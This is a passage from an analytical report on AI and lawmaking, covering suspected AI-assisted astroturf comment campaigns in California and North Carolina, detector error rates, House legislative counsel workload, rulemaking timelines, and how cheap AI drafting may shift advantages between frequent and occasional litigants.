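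District staff became suspicious when one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written, and several emails came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

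Coverage of the case often conflates three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that AI wrote the emails, that CiviClick used people's names without their consent, and that the emails changed the vote.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is the weakest. Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters, but software could produce these without a language model by combining stock paragraphs. The Los Angeles Times could not establish how the campaign had used AI, and the district never concluded that AI had written the emails.

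The evidence on consent is better but still limited. Three of the five people who replied denied writing to the district, which is serious for them but doesn't establish that 60 percent of the 20,000 emails were forged. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They also chose whether to reply, and someone who had never written to the district might be more likely to reply out of alarm, or less likely because they took the message for spam. The shared address doesn't prove forgery either, because advocacy software can send emails on behalf of people who have agreed. Klink says the campaign's goal was "real emails from real voters".

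Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said in the sponsored interview, which was an advertisement, that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". But when the newspaper asked, Klink described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

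The board had other reasons to vote no. In the weeks before the meeting, Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor appointed by President Trump, warned that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people took part in the meeting, and many opponents were worried about the cost of upgrading their homes for electric appliances. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so either the emails or the prosecutor's warning could have mattered even by moving only one or two members.

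The EPA rarely seems to change a rule because of a campaign's size, but the same may not be true of the South Coast board, whose members include local elected officials. These officials may care more than career staff about how many residents object, and 20,000 emails stand out when the usual number is below ten.

A law-following AI agent could have identified the half million people, drafted a personal message for everyone who agreed to send one, and started again as soon as the rules changed, all without forging any signatures. If CiviClick had everyone's consent, the whole campaign may have been lawful.

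### A pipeline and a water heater rule

CiviClick was also behind emails in 2025 that urged the commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, to support 24 miles of new gas pipeline. E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* reports that one commissioner, Dan Besse, became suspicious when a message arrived from an address beginning with "sexdemon". Hundreds of nearly identical messages followed. Two commissioners said that when they replied, constituents told them they hadn't sent the emails and didn't know what they were about.

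The campaign's defenders said that constituents had sent the emails themselves from a web page where they could check the draft. But *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (Carolina Political Review, 2025) reports that an employee of Williams, the pipeline company, told the board it had engaged "groups" that opted in on the basis of supporting energy infrastructure. He did not confirm that every sender had agreed to the specific message, and general support for energy infrastructure does not amount to agreeing to a letter about a particular pipeline. The emails' near-identical wording also suggests that if AI helped write them, it did little to disguise their common source.

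Firms can run such campaigns without AI or false names. Webb (2025) reports in *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* that Energy Citizens, an advocacy group that gets money from the American Petroleum Institute, has coached hundreds of supporters on what to tell agencies. Steven Balla, who has researched EPA campaigns, told Webb that this is mass mobilization, not astroturfing, provided that the speakers are real and believe what they say.

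People in the San Francisco Bay Area have also denied sending emails that went out in their names. A coalition backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group, used the Speak4 platform to email members of the regional air district's board. The emails cited what homeowners would pay to replace gas water heaters and asked for more economic studies. A watchdog group obtained 85 of them through a public records request. In March 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that at least ten had been sent in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). The Sierra Club supports the air district's rules, so it has a stake in the dispute. Speak4 advertises AI features, but that doesn't show that AI wrote these emails.

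In October, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) added that Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for. Chevron made the payment after the Chronicle published its findings in March, and therefore after the Council's coalition had sent the emails that the newspaper examined. The money may have supported the Council's later lobbying.

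Opponents of the water heater rule then got part of what they wanted. The rule, which the district adopted in 2023, would have required any replacement heater to emit no nitrogen oxides starting in January 2027. On November 4, 2026, the board postponed that date by a year and exempted low-income owners and homes without enough space or electrical capacity, according to Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026) reports that the vote was 16–1 and that up to half of owners replacing a heater could skip the switch to a heat pump.

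As in the dryer example, the rule's opponents won a delay before anyone had to comply. But the 85 emails probably had little effect on the final vote. The Chronicle's report had been public for more than seven months by then, and the board's chair attributed the amendments to questions about cost and implementation.

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign in February 2026, and widened the request to the Bay Area in March. Twenty-two state and local officials made a similar request, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. When Takemura reported on the South Coast case that spring, no formal investigation had begun. An investigator with the power to demand CiviClick's records could establish who paid, who consented and whether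 AI wrote the emails, but perhaps not in time to affect a rule. New York's findings on the 2017 docket, for example, came more than three years after the FCC voted.

### What detectors have counted

The Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, looked for AI writing in 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, one about moving telephone networks to internet technology and the other about satellite licensing. The institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that the detector Pangram rated 131 of the comments as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. The institute had Claude write the post announcing this result.

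Pangram split one of the comments in between, a filing by the satellite company Embratel, into 17 overlapping passages. The first seven, which included the company's positions on foreign ownership and surety bonds, scored 4 percent or less for AI. Most of the later passages, on more routine matters such as reporting requirements, scored above 50 percent. The institute thinks that lawyers wrote the core and used AI for the formulaic parts. If so, AI saved Embratel some drafting time but didn't supply its main arguments.

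These proceedings attracted mostly companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations, which have little reason to pose as ordinary citizens. The institute acknowledges that the proceedings therefore provide little evidence about mass comment campaigns.

Detector studies of other kinds of text have found much higher shares. By August 2026, nearly 25 percent of webpages in a sample of more than five million contained AI-generated text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), though the share was much lower on government sites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of roughly 40 percent for news contributions on Medium and Quora, but only about 2.5 percent for Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), a detector flagged as many as 20 percent of United Nations press releases from 2024 and less than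 1 percent of a sample of political comments on Reddit from the same year. Because the shares vary so much between sites, none of these figures can substitute for a count of AI-generated comments on a proposed rule.

The counts also depend on how often detectors flag human writing or miss AI writing. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) gives an idea of both error rates in journal articles. Before generative AI became popular, the detector flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of articles each month, nearly all presumably false alarms. It flagged only 40 percent of later papers whose authors disclosed using a language model, although some of those authors may have used AI just to polish a few sentences.

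Suppose a docket holds 10,000 comments, of which AI wrote 1,000. A detector that catches 40 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 percent of human text would flag 400 AI comments and 180 human ones. The total, 580, is well below the true number, and yet almost a third of the flagged comments come from people who wrote their own. A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

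true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, that is (0.058 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 10 percent. The study of webpages uses a more elaborate correction of this kind, while the institute's study of FCC comments uses none. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, Pangram would flag about three out of 144 human-written comments on average, so people might have written both of the comments it flagged. Pangram may well be more accurate than that, but a count this small can't establish whether AI wrote any of the comments.

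A commenter's risk of being wrongly flagged can be higher than a detector's average error rate. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that detectors can fail on translated text and on kinds of writing they were not built for, and that they can flag some groups of authors more often than others. People who write in a second language could be one such group. Detectors also can't check whether the person named on a comment agreed to it. A detector would have passed a form letter signed with a stolen name in 2017, but it would flag a sincere comment that a resident wrote with AI help.

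The California and North Carolina cases are no better a measure of how common AI campaigns are, because most came to light through carelessness. One sender's address was absurd, one email thanked the wrong official, and in the South Coast case the consultant took credit in an advertisement. A campaign that obtained real consent and varied its wording would probably have attracted no attention. Discovery also depends on who investigates. Environmental groups and an energy watchdog pursued the California cases, so a similar campaign by supporters of a clean air rule might have been less likely to come to light. Running a detector on the South Coast emails and interviewing a random sample of the people named on them would be more informative than either kind of evidence has been so far.

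### Duplicates, identity checks and AI sorting

Agencies have for years handled mass campaigns by removing duplicates. Balla told Webb that when the EPA receives a million identical comments, it posts one and notes the number of copies. CiviClick uses this practice as a selling point in *Winning at the Statehouse*, which tells trade associations that legislators' offices count form letters as a single item, whereas a hundred personalized emails "routinely" move a vote. This claim is also advertising, but it explains why a client would pay for personalized emails.

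A search for exact copies misses comments reworded by AI, just as it misses reworded model bills. Twenty thousand versions of one complaint about cost would look like 20,000 separately written comments. An agency could group them by meaning. A federal agency would lose little by doing so, because it has to answer a significant point only once, however many people make it. Grouping is a harder fit for a local board that wants to know how many residents object, because it would put the campaign's emails together with those of people who came up with the same complaint on their own.

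Identity checks address forgery more directly. Only 3 percent of the people the South Coast district contacted replied, so checking after the fact isn't enough. The district is considering a secure comment portal and a system that would require human verification for every submission, according to Takemura and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in the magazine, suggests asking for something small like a ZIP code, because intrusive checks discourage people from commenting. But a ZIP code would not stop a firm that already has a database of voters' addresses. A confirmation link sent to the named person would stop more forgeries, but it would also exclude real commenters who never click it. Households that belong to no group would not get the reminders to click that a trade association can send its members.

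Some agencies want to use AI to process the comments they receive. California is using it to sift feedback on how AI affects jobs, according to Planning Magazine, much as some federal agencies already do with comments on rules. Other agencies are considering ways to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

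Discarding comments that software flags as AI-written is riskier than sorting them. If people had written all 20,000 comments in a docket, a filter with a 2 percent false alarm rate would discard 400 of them. If one of these raised a significant point, the software's error would cause the agency to leave it unanswered. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn agency actions involving AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

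A filter for AI text would also reject comments from real residents who openly use AI to say what they think, but it would let through a forged letter typed by hand. Planning Magazine reports, for example, that an AI service in the United Kingdom lets people register an objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review.

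## Workload records on whether drafting slows law down

Most bills in Congress pass through an office of lawyers that records its workload. These records, together with counts of bills and laws, show how much legal text members request and how little of it advances. If a shortage of drafting were limiting how many laws pass, adding drafters should increase that number.

### Thirty thousand bills and 274 laws

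The House Office of the Legislative Counsel is a nonpartisan staff that turns members' ideas into statutory text. The *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, which the head of the office gave to a budget subcommittee in 2025, reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Members introduced 10,564 bills in the House in that Congress, about a third as many. The two totals don't cover exactly the same bills, because members can introduce text that the office did not write.

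According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, 274 bills became law. That is fewer than one for every hundred bills the House office prepared, and some of the 274 started in the Senate, which has its own drafting office. The count leaves out small bills that Congress folded into large ones, but the gap is still very large.

Six years earlier the office had far fewer lawyers, and Congress passed many more laws.

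| | 115th Congress (2017–2018) | 118th Congress (2023–2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in the House drafting office, second year | 47 | 68 | +45% |
| Bills introduced in the House | 7,401 | 10,564 | +43% |
| Laws enacted, both chambers | 443 | 274 | −38% |

The House hired more lawyers because demand was growing, so the hiring may not have caused the rise in bills. Political control also differed, with Republicans holding both chambers and the presidency in 2017–2018 and the parties sharing power in 2023–2024. Republicans have controlled all three again since January 2025, but the number of laws enacted has not recovered. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 laws from the 2025 session, and the Archives' *Public Laws* lists 77 from the 2026 session up to November 23.

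### A surge that faded

Requests to the office rose by 72 percent in the first 60 days of the current Congress, from 3,271 to 5,623. Press reports about AI now cite this figure, but in 2025 Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. He mentioned AI only as something his office was studying.

The rise also didn't last. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports Burke's March 2026 testimony, which covered the first 13 months of the Congress. Requests rose by only 5.7 percent, from 21,979 in the earlier Congress to 23,239 in the current one. Subtracting the first 60 days from both totals leaves 18,708 and 17,616, a fall of about 6 percent. The early rise seems to reflect members sending requests sooner more than sending additional ones.

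These figures end in early 2026, so they can't show what AI is doing now. House offices couldn't sign up for Microsoft's Copilot until January 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, although many staff already used other chatbots.

### Repairing AI drafts

A steady number of requests can still mean more work if each one takes longer. Politico reported in August 2026 that this was happening, after speaking to eight current or former officials who had dealt with the office. One anonymous person who had advised the office on technology said, as quoted by The Next Web, that the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch.

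Nobody has published timings that would confirm this. Burke was more cautious in his own testimony, writing that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" and that text written outside the office, by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. By his account, a trade association's model bill creates the same kind of extra work as a chatbot's draft.

Some of the errors are mechanical, such as a citation to the wrong section of the US Code, while others involve policy choices that nobody has made. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble telling whether a sum should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A human drafter would ask the member's staff which one they wanted. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity*, Ward Hussey,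 the leading House tax drafter for decades, questioned staff about their policy before he wrote anything. A chatbot can insert a plausible term where no choice has been made, and the lawyer who reviews the draft then has to work out whether anyone intended it.

Small delays matter in an office that is already near its limit. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week and receives 12 requests that take eight hours each, 96 hours in total. If three of them arrive as AI drafts that take ten hours each to repair, the total rises to 102 hours, and a backlog starts to build even though the number of requests hasn't changed.

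Hiring helps slowly, because the lawyers who know a field best also have to train the newcomers. Better software may help sooner. The House already has a tool that shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence, which should catch many bad citations. The drafting office is also testing Copilot for legal research. But when the Congressional Research Service, which summarizes bills for members, tried AI on its backlog, fewer than 3 percent of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

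Burke's office has also created a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. This suits a member who only wants to make a point with a bill. It also helps a firm like Tarn, the dryer maker in the earlier example, whose own lawyers can check an AI draft before a friendly member submits it. A member with a rough draft and no lawyers has to wait in the longer queue.

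### Who decides on the words

For *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting*, Oei and Osofsky (2019) interviewed 26 current and former government staff who had worked on tax bills. All of them said the House and Senate drafting offices were mainly responsible for the wording. Members of Congress almost never read it, and usually took an interest only when an affected group complained.

That control has loosened. People who had worked with Hussey in the 1980s could not imagine him accepting a lobbyist's draft. More recent staff said lobbyists sometimes offered text, which a member might then promote, though several added that drafters didn't take such text too seriously. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require full statutory language, instead of descriptions of policy, for the sessions in which it amends bills. Some interviewees thought this gave staff more to write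 and led them to seek more help from lobbyists. If so, a language model used by staff could replace some of the lobbyists' drafting.

Staff also defended bills against lobbyists by sometimes keeping the text from members until late, so that members could not leak it to interests that might kill the bill. This defense is weaker if Tarn's AI agents can read a thousand pages overnight and find the sentence that affects dryers.

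These interviews cover only tax law. Participants recommended one another, and the House drafting office declined to take part, so the sample may lean toward people with similar views.

### What takes the time in Congress

The House tax committee spent 26 days between September and December 1985 amending the bill that became the 1986 tax reform. Drafters wrote up the changes as the committee made them, often in the middle of the night. Faster drafting would have reduced this night work, but the members would still have needed the 26 days to agree.

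One of Oei and Osofsky's interviewees guessed that passing a clearer version of a tax code section could take hundreds of hours, even if its meaning stayed the same. Some members would suspect a hidden change, and others would try to attach changes of their own. A language model could write the new wording in minutes, but that would not solve either problem.

Floor time is scarce too. The House was in session for about 505 hours from January through November 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity*. If it had received bills at the previous Congress's pace and divided all its time equally among them, each would have had about six minutes. The 2026 *Résumé* lists about 378 hours for the first eight months of that year. In both periods the House sat for about three hours and twenty minutes per day in session. It could sit longer, but most bills never reach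 the floor because committees don't advance them.

Opponents can also stop a bill at several veto points. In the Senate, most contested bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster. A budget procedure called reconciliation needs only a majority, but under the Byrd Rule senators can strike out provisions that don't mainly concern the budget, so wording can decide whether a provision survives. In January 2026 a group of House Republicans presented a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with an AI tool meant to write text that complies with the rule. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes the tool. It may save a few rounds of redrafting, but the plan still needs a majority in both chambers.

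When a majority already agrees, Congress can move quickly without AI. It passed the 2017 tax law less than seven weeks after its introduction.

### What takes the time in an agency

Faster drafting can't shorten the waiting periods in federal rulemaking. The White House office that reviews important rules normally has up to 90 days to examine the proposed dryer limit and up to 90 more for the final version. The public comment period lasts 60 days, and a major rule usually can't take effect until 60 days after publication. Together these periods can last ten months.

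The Department of Energy must also estimate the costs and benefits of its limit. AI can speed up the calculations and the search for existing studies, but somebody still has to test the dryers. If the Department wants to ask ten or more manufacturers the same questions, federal law usually requires it to invite public comment on the questions first, for 60 days and then for another 30.

In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken more than seven years on average to develop and issue each workplace safety standard it released between 1981 and 2010. The slowest took 19 years. The auditor attributed the delays to procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the demanding review that courts apply to these standards.

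A simple formula gives the most that faster drafting can save. If drafting takes up a share d of the total time, and AI makes it s times faster, the new total as a share of the old one is

(1 − d) + d/s.

If a rule takes 48 months and drafting takes six of them, drafting's share of the total time, d, is 0.125. If AI made drafting ten times faster, the rule would take 42.6 months, or 11 percent less time, and even instant drafting would save only 12.5 percent.

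Court review adds more time. The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in December 2017, seven months after proposing the repeal, despite the millions of fake comments. A federal appeals court ruled 22 months later, in October 2019, upholding most of the repeal but sending some issues back to the agency.

### Faster ways to change what a rule requires

Firms don't always need a new statute or a full rulemaking. Several other channels have fewer stages, so drafting takes up a larger share of the total time. If Tarn needs four weeks to write a request for guidance and the Department takes four weeks to answer, instant drafting cuts the total from eight weeks to four.

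| Channel | Why it is faster | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | An agency can usually issue it without inviting comments | It has no binding force of its own, and later officials can withdraw it |
| Waiver | An agency exempts one company or group from a rule | The statute has to allow waivers |
| Interim rule | It takes effect before the agency considers comments | The agency needs a good reason or permission from Congress, and courts can reject the reason |
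| Non-enforcement | Officials decide not to pursue violations | The law stays in force, and later officials may enforce it |
| Local law | One council or board can decide | State or federal law may override it |

Agencies often use the faster channels. In another 2012 report, the Government Accountability Office found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Waiver decisions can also have short deadlines. The Clean Air Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days to decide whether to exempt a small refinery from renewable fuel requirements because of economic hardship.

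Declining to enforce a law can be faster still. A law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it took effect on January 19, 2025. The next day President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times.

A law-following AI should treat a waiver and non-enforcement differently. If Tarn gets a waiver from the limit, its agent can lawfully sell the 2.6 kilowatt-hour dryer. If officials instead announce that they won't pursue violations, the limit still applies, so a law-following agent would still refuse to sell the dryer, even though an agent that obeys the law only to avoid penalties would start selling it.

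In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The councilman who proposed it revealed only afterward that ChatGPT had written it from a short prompt. His colleagues had little reason to oppose the idea, regardless of who wrote the text.

### Where drafting does hold people back

Most state legislators have much less help than members of Congress. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing bills. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, uses language models to do research, write early drafts, check particular provisions and produce short explanations for colleagues whose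 support she wants. AI can let such legislators produce bills they otherwise could not, and it may make them less dependent on model bills from firms.

In Congress, drafting matters most for amendments to bills that are almost certain to pass. The drafting office prepared 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress, 46 percent more than the 14,682 it prepared in the 114th (2015 and 2016).

The annual defense bill attracts many amendments. Members filed more than 1,387 to the version for 2025 after it left committee at 1,008 pages. The House agreed to 338, about one in four, and the bill grew to 1,484 pages. An amendment to this bill had a far better chance of House approval than an ordinary bill has of becoming law, though the Senate could still remove it.

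Review is also weakest on very large bills. One of Oei and Osofsky's interviewees recalled that the usual process broke down at the end of a session, when members' staff drafted parts of a huge bill and the drafting office gave them only a cursory look. AI-written text already reaches the defense bill with little checking. In 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of an amendment that still contained "Claude responded". Luna said AI had not written the amendment itself. House guidance forbids staff to finalize legislation with AI, but nobody The Washington Post asked knew of anyone punished for breaking the rules.

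Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued in *How AI could write our laws* (2023) that AI could help lobbyists find small changes to a bill that greatly benefit a narrow interest. They called such changes "microlegislation", a term from the political scientist Amy McKay. Ballou's example of credits and deductions shows how much one word can be worth. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a $100 million deduction saves a profitable company $21 million, while a $100 million credit can save it the full $100 million.

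Congress would probably notice that change, because its tax experts estimate what such provisions cost the Treasury. But a definition of "normal load" that leaves out a dryer's most wasteful settings costs the Treasury almost nothing, so a budget estimate would not reveal it. Households would pay for it through their electricity bills. Such mistakes and favors can also last, since Oei and Osofsky's interviewees said Congress rarely corrects laws an earlier Congress enacted.

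Sanders and Schneier described a possibility, and nobody has yet shown that a provision of this kind found by AI became law. The same tools could help a consumer group or a committee's staff search a bill for hidden favors. But Tarn knows which definitions affect its costs, while anyone checking the bill has to look for favors to every industry.

### Governments that draft with AI

Governments are also trying to speed up their own drafting. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. Officials wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, and the department's top lawyer said rules only had to be good enough.

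Virginia has used AI mainly for review. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI scan of the state's regulations and guidance for duplication, needlessly complex language and conflicts with statutes. This is a more modest job than writing new rules, and officials can check each suggestion against the statute.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the country would use AI to help write and amend laws, and that its government expected lawmaking to become 70 percent faster. By the formula above, faster drafting alone could achieve this only if drafting took up at least 70 percent of the time. Drafting is more likely to take up that much of the time in the UAE, where no elected legislature can block the government's bills, than in the United States. The government also wants AI to track the effects of laws and suggest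 changes, which could save time outside drafting.

In the United States, drafting a rule faster can cause delays later if a court rejects the rule. If a model invents a study or misreads an objection and nobody catches the error, the agency may have to repeat part of the process.

Suppose AI saves five months of drafting and a defeat in court delays a rule by two years. AI would still save time on average unless it raised the chance of defeat by more than about 21 percentage points. An agency that cares mostly about speed might accept a higher risk of defeat, but the companies and households subject to the rule would face more uncertainty about what the law requires.

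Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, plans to propose a constitutional amendment that would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decisions in making it. Her proposal would still allow AI for research and analysis. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026), Krell did not explain how anyone would determine whether AI had replaced human decisions.

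### Which stages speed up and which clog

AI already speeds up first drafts, amendments, summaries and legal research. It should also help firms adapt a request to each agency or state. It does not shorten the waiting periods required by law or the time legislators need to reach agreement.

Backlogs are most likely at stages where a limited number of people have to check what others send. The House drafting office is the clearest case, although the evidence there is still mostly testimony and interviews. Committees have less capacity to handle extra text than they once did. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that Congress's research, audit and budget agencies have lost 45 percent of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s. Agencies that must answer comments face a similar problem, and AI summaries solve it only if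 they keep the unusual objections.

A review backlog doesn't hurt everyone equally. If review slows down, new limits on dryers arrive later, and Tarn can keep selling its cheapest model longer. Tarn can also ask for guidance or a waiver, which may take only weeks, while a consumer group that wants a stricter limit usually needs a full rulemaking.

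## Court and complaint records on frequent and occasional litigants

Courts also make law, because when an appeals court interprets an unclear rule, its decision becomes precedent that the courts below it must follow in later cases. A firm that is often in court has some control over which questions reach appeals courts, while a household that sues once has almost none. Language models have made legal documents cheap to produce for both. Court and complaint records show a large increase in filings since that change, but they contain much less evidence about who has gained.

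### Why frequent litigants come out ahead

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) examines how differences between parties affect the legal system, whereas most studies start with the rules and their effects on people. Galanter's repeat players, or frequent litigants, include insurers and finance companies, while his one-shotters, or occasional litigants, include a spouse in a divorce and a person injured in a car crash.

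The argument starts from the advantages of practice. An insurer that has handled thousands of crash claims has staff who know the law and the court's clerks, has experts ready, and spends little on each new case. Opponents believe its threats to go to trial because it has a reputation to protect. It can also accept losing some cases if it does well over the whole series, whereas an injured driver with one large claim may accept a low offer to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

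These advantages lead to the one that matters most for lawmaking, which Galanter called playing for rules. A repeat player cares how a decision will affect its future cases, so it may give up money in one case to get a better rule for the rest. It can lobby for the rule, settle cases that might set a bad precedent, and fight those that might set a good one.

### When a $2,000 claim is worth $400,000

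Suppose Tarn has sold 1,000 dryers that use more electricity at home than their labels state. Tarn owes each buyer $2,000 if the law makes the label binding for everyday use, and nothing otherwise. While no court has decided the question, each claim costs Tarn $200 on average, because most buyers give up or settle for little.

One household gets as far as an appeals court, where it has a 30 percent chance of winning. Tarn compares two expected costs:

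Let the court decide: 0.3 × 1,000 × $2,000 = $600,000  
Settle: the payment + 999 × $200 = the payment + $199,800

Tarn is therefore better off settling for any sum up to $400,200, which is 200 times what the household could win. The household expects only $600 from a ruling, so it gains by accepting $5,000 and keeping the settlement quiet, which leaves the other 999 buyers without a precedent.

A second household has a much weaker case, with only a 5 percent chance of winning. A ruling in this case would cost Tarn an expected $100,000, which is less than leaving the question open would cost. Tarn would therefore refuse to settle and would spend almost $100,000 on lawyers to get the ruling. If it keeps choosing this way, most precedents on dryer labels will come from weak cases like this one, even if every judge is fair. Choosing which cases to settle is legal, so a law-following AI agent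 could help Tarn do it.

Tarn can't always choose. A court may decide on narrower grounds, a state attorney general may sue and refuse to settle, and a class action may combine all 1,000 claims into one.

Older studies of US trial courts fit the broad pattern. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, governments have generally won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. But a lender that sues over an unpaid loan usually has a strong case, so it would often win even without an advantage from experience. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert reviewed 25 years of research and argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, and that it was still unclear whether the "haves" come out ahead.

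### Which of these advantages AI removes

| Repeat player's advantage | Likely effect of cheap AI |
|---|---|
| Knowing the law and writing the documents | Shrinks, because a household can get both for almost nothing |
| Low cost per case | Shrinks in part, but a firm still spreads the cost of tests and experts over many cases |
| Data on past cases | Remains or grows, because a firm's model can search settlements that nobody else can see |
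| Relations with court staff and officials | Remains |
| Spreading risk over many claims | Remains |
| Choosing which case to settle or appeal | Remains |

Current models also do the easier parts of legal work better than the whole job. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a legal benchmark. A model can meet most of a task's requirements without fully passing it, but a household may lose its case by missing a single deadline.

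Cheap filing makes it harder to buy off opponents. If 50 households reach the appeals court at once, Tarn can still afford to pay each of them up to $8,200. But all 50 have to accept, and a single household that wants a ruling on principle can refuse.

A service that uses AI to handle claims for thousands of households would be a repeat player itself. It could compare their settlements and pick the strongest case to appeal. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* summarizes Galanter's question of whether the "have-nots" could achieve reform through such coordinated action. Companies that file flight-delay claims in bulk for a share of the payout already do something similar. But they have a reason to settle quickly, because they earn no immediate fee from a better rule for future passengers.

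### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs who represented themselves, known as pro se plaintiffs, filed 11.33 percent of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 percent of those after it. Their share had been almost flat for years, then grew by about three percentage points a year and reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Pro se filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by only 3 percent.

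To find out whether AI had written any of the new complaints, Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 pro se complaints about civil rights or other federal statutes. The measure flags complaints that score high on a combination of three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share. That left 13.9 percent of the freely written complaints and 4.3 percent of those on court forms, which have less room for AI prose.

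Almost anything that grew steadily over those three years would have risen in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, as the flagged share did. A separate test in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives stronger evidence. It used the detector Pangram to check 1,600 federal complaints by people with and without lawyers. Pangram flagged one of the 800 filed between 2019 and 2022, and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

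AI may not have caused the rise in pro se litigation. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain it. The debt explanation fits poorly because people who fall behind on their debts usually end up as defendants, and Shah and Levy found that the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with only the plaintiff unrepresented nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only the defendant unrepresented fell slightly. Weaker enforcement may have led more people to sue for themselves in 2025, but the pro se share had already risen in 2024.

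Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes legal AI benchmarks, used prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts as a comparison, because a change in court fees or record-keeping should affect both groups. By 2025, self-representation outside prison had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison has two weaknesses. About nine in ten prisoners' petitions were already filed without a lawyer, which leaves little room for growth, and an economic shock could affect only people outside prison.

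Differences between types of cases are more convincing. In civil rights cases, where plaintiffs often have to write a long complaint, the pro se share rose from 26 to 38 percent. It barely changed in intellectual property cases, which require specialist knowledge. Small-claims filings in California, which need only a one-page form, didn't rise. We would expect this pattern if the effort of drafting had been keeping people out of court.

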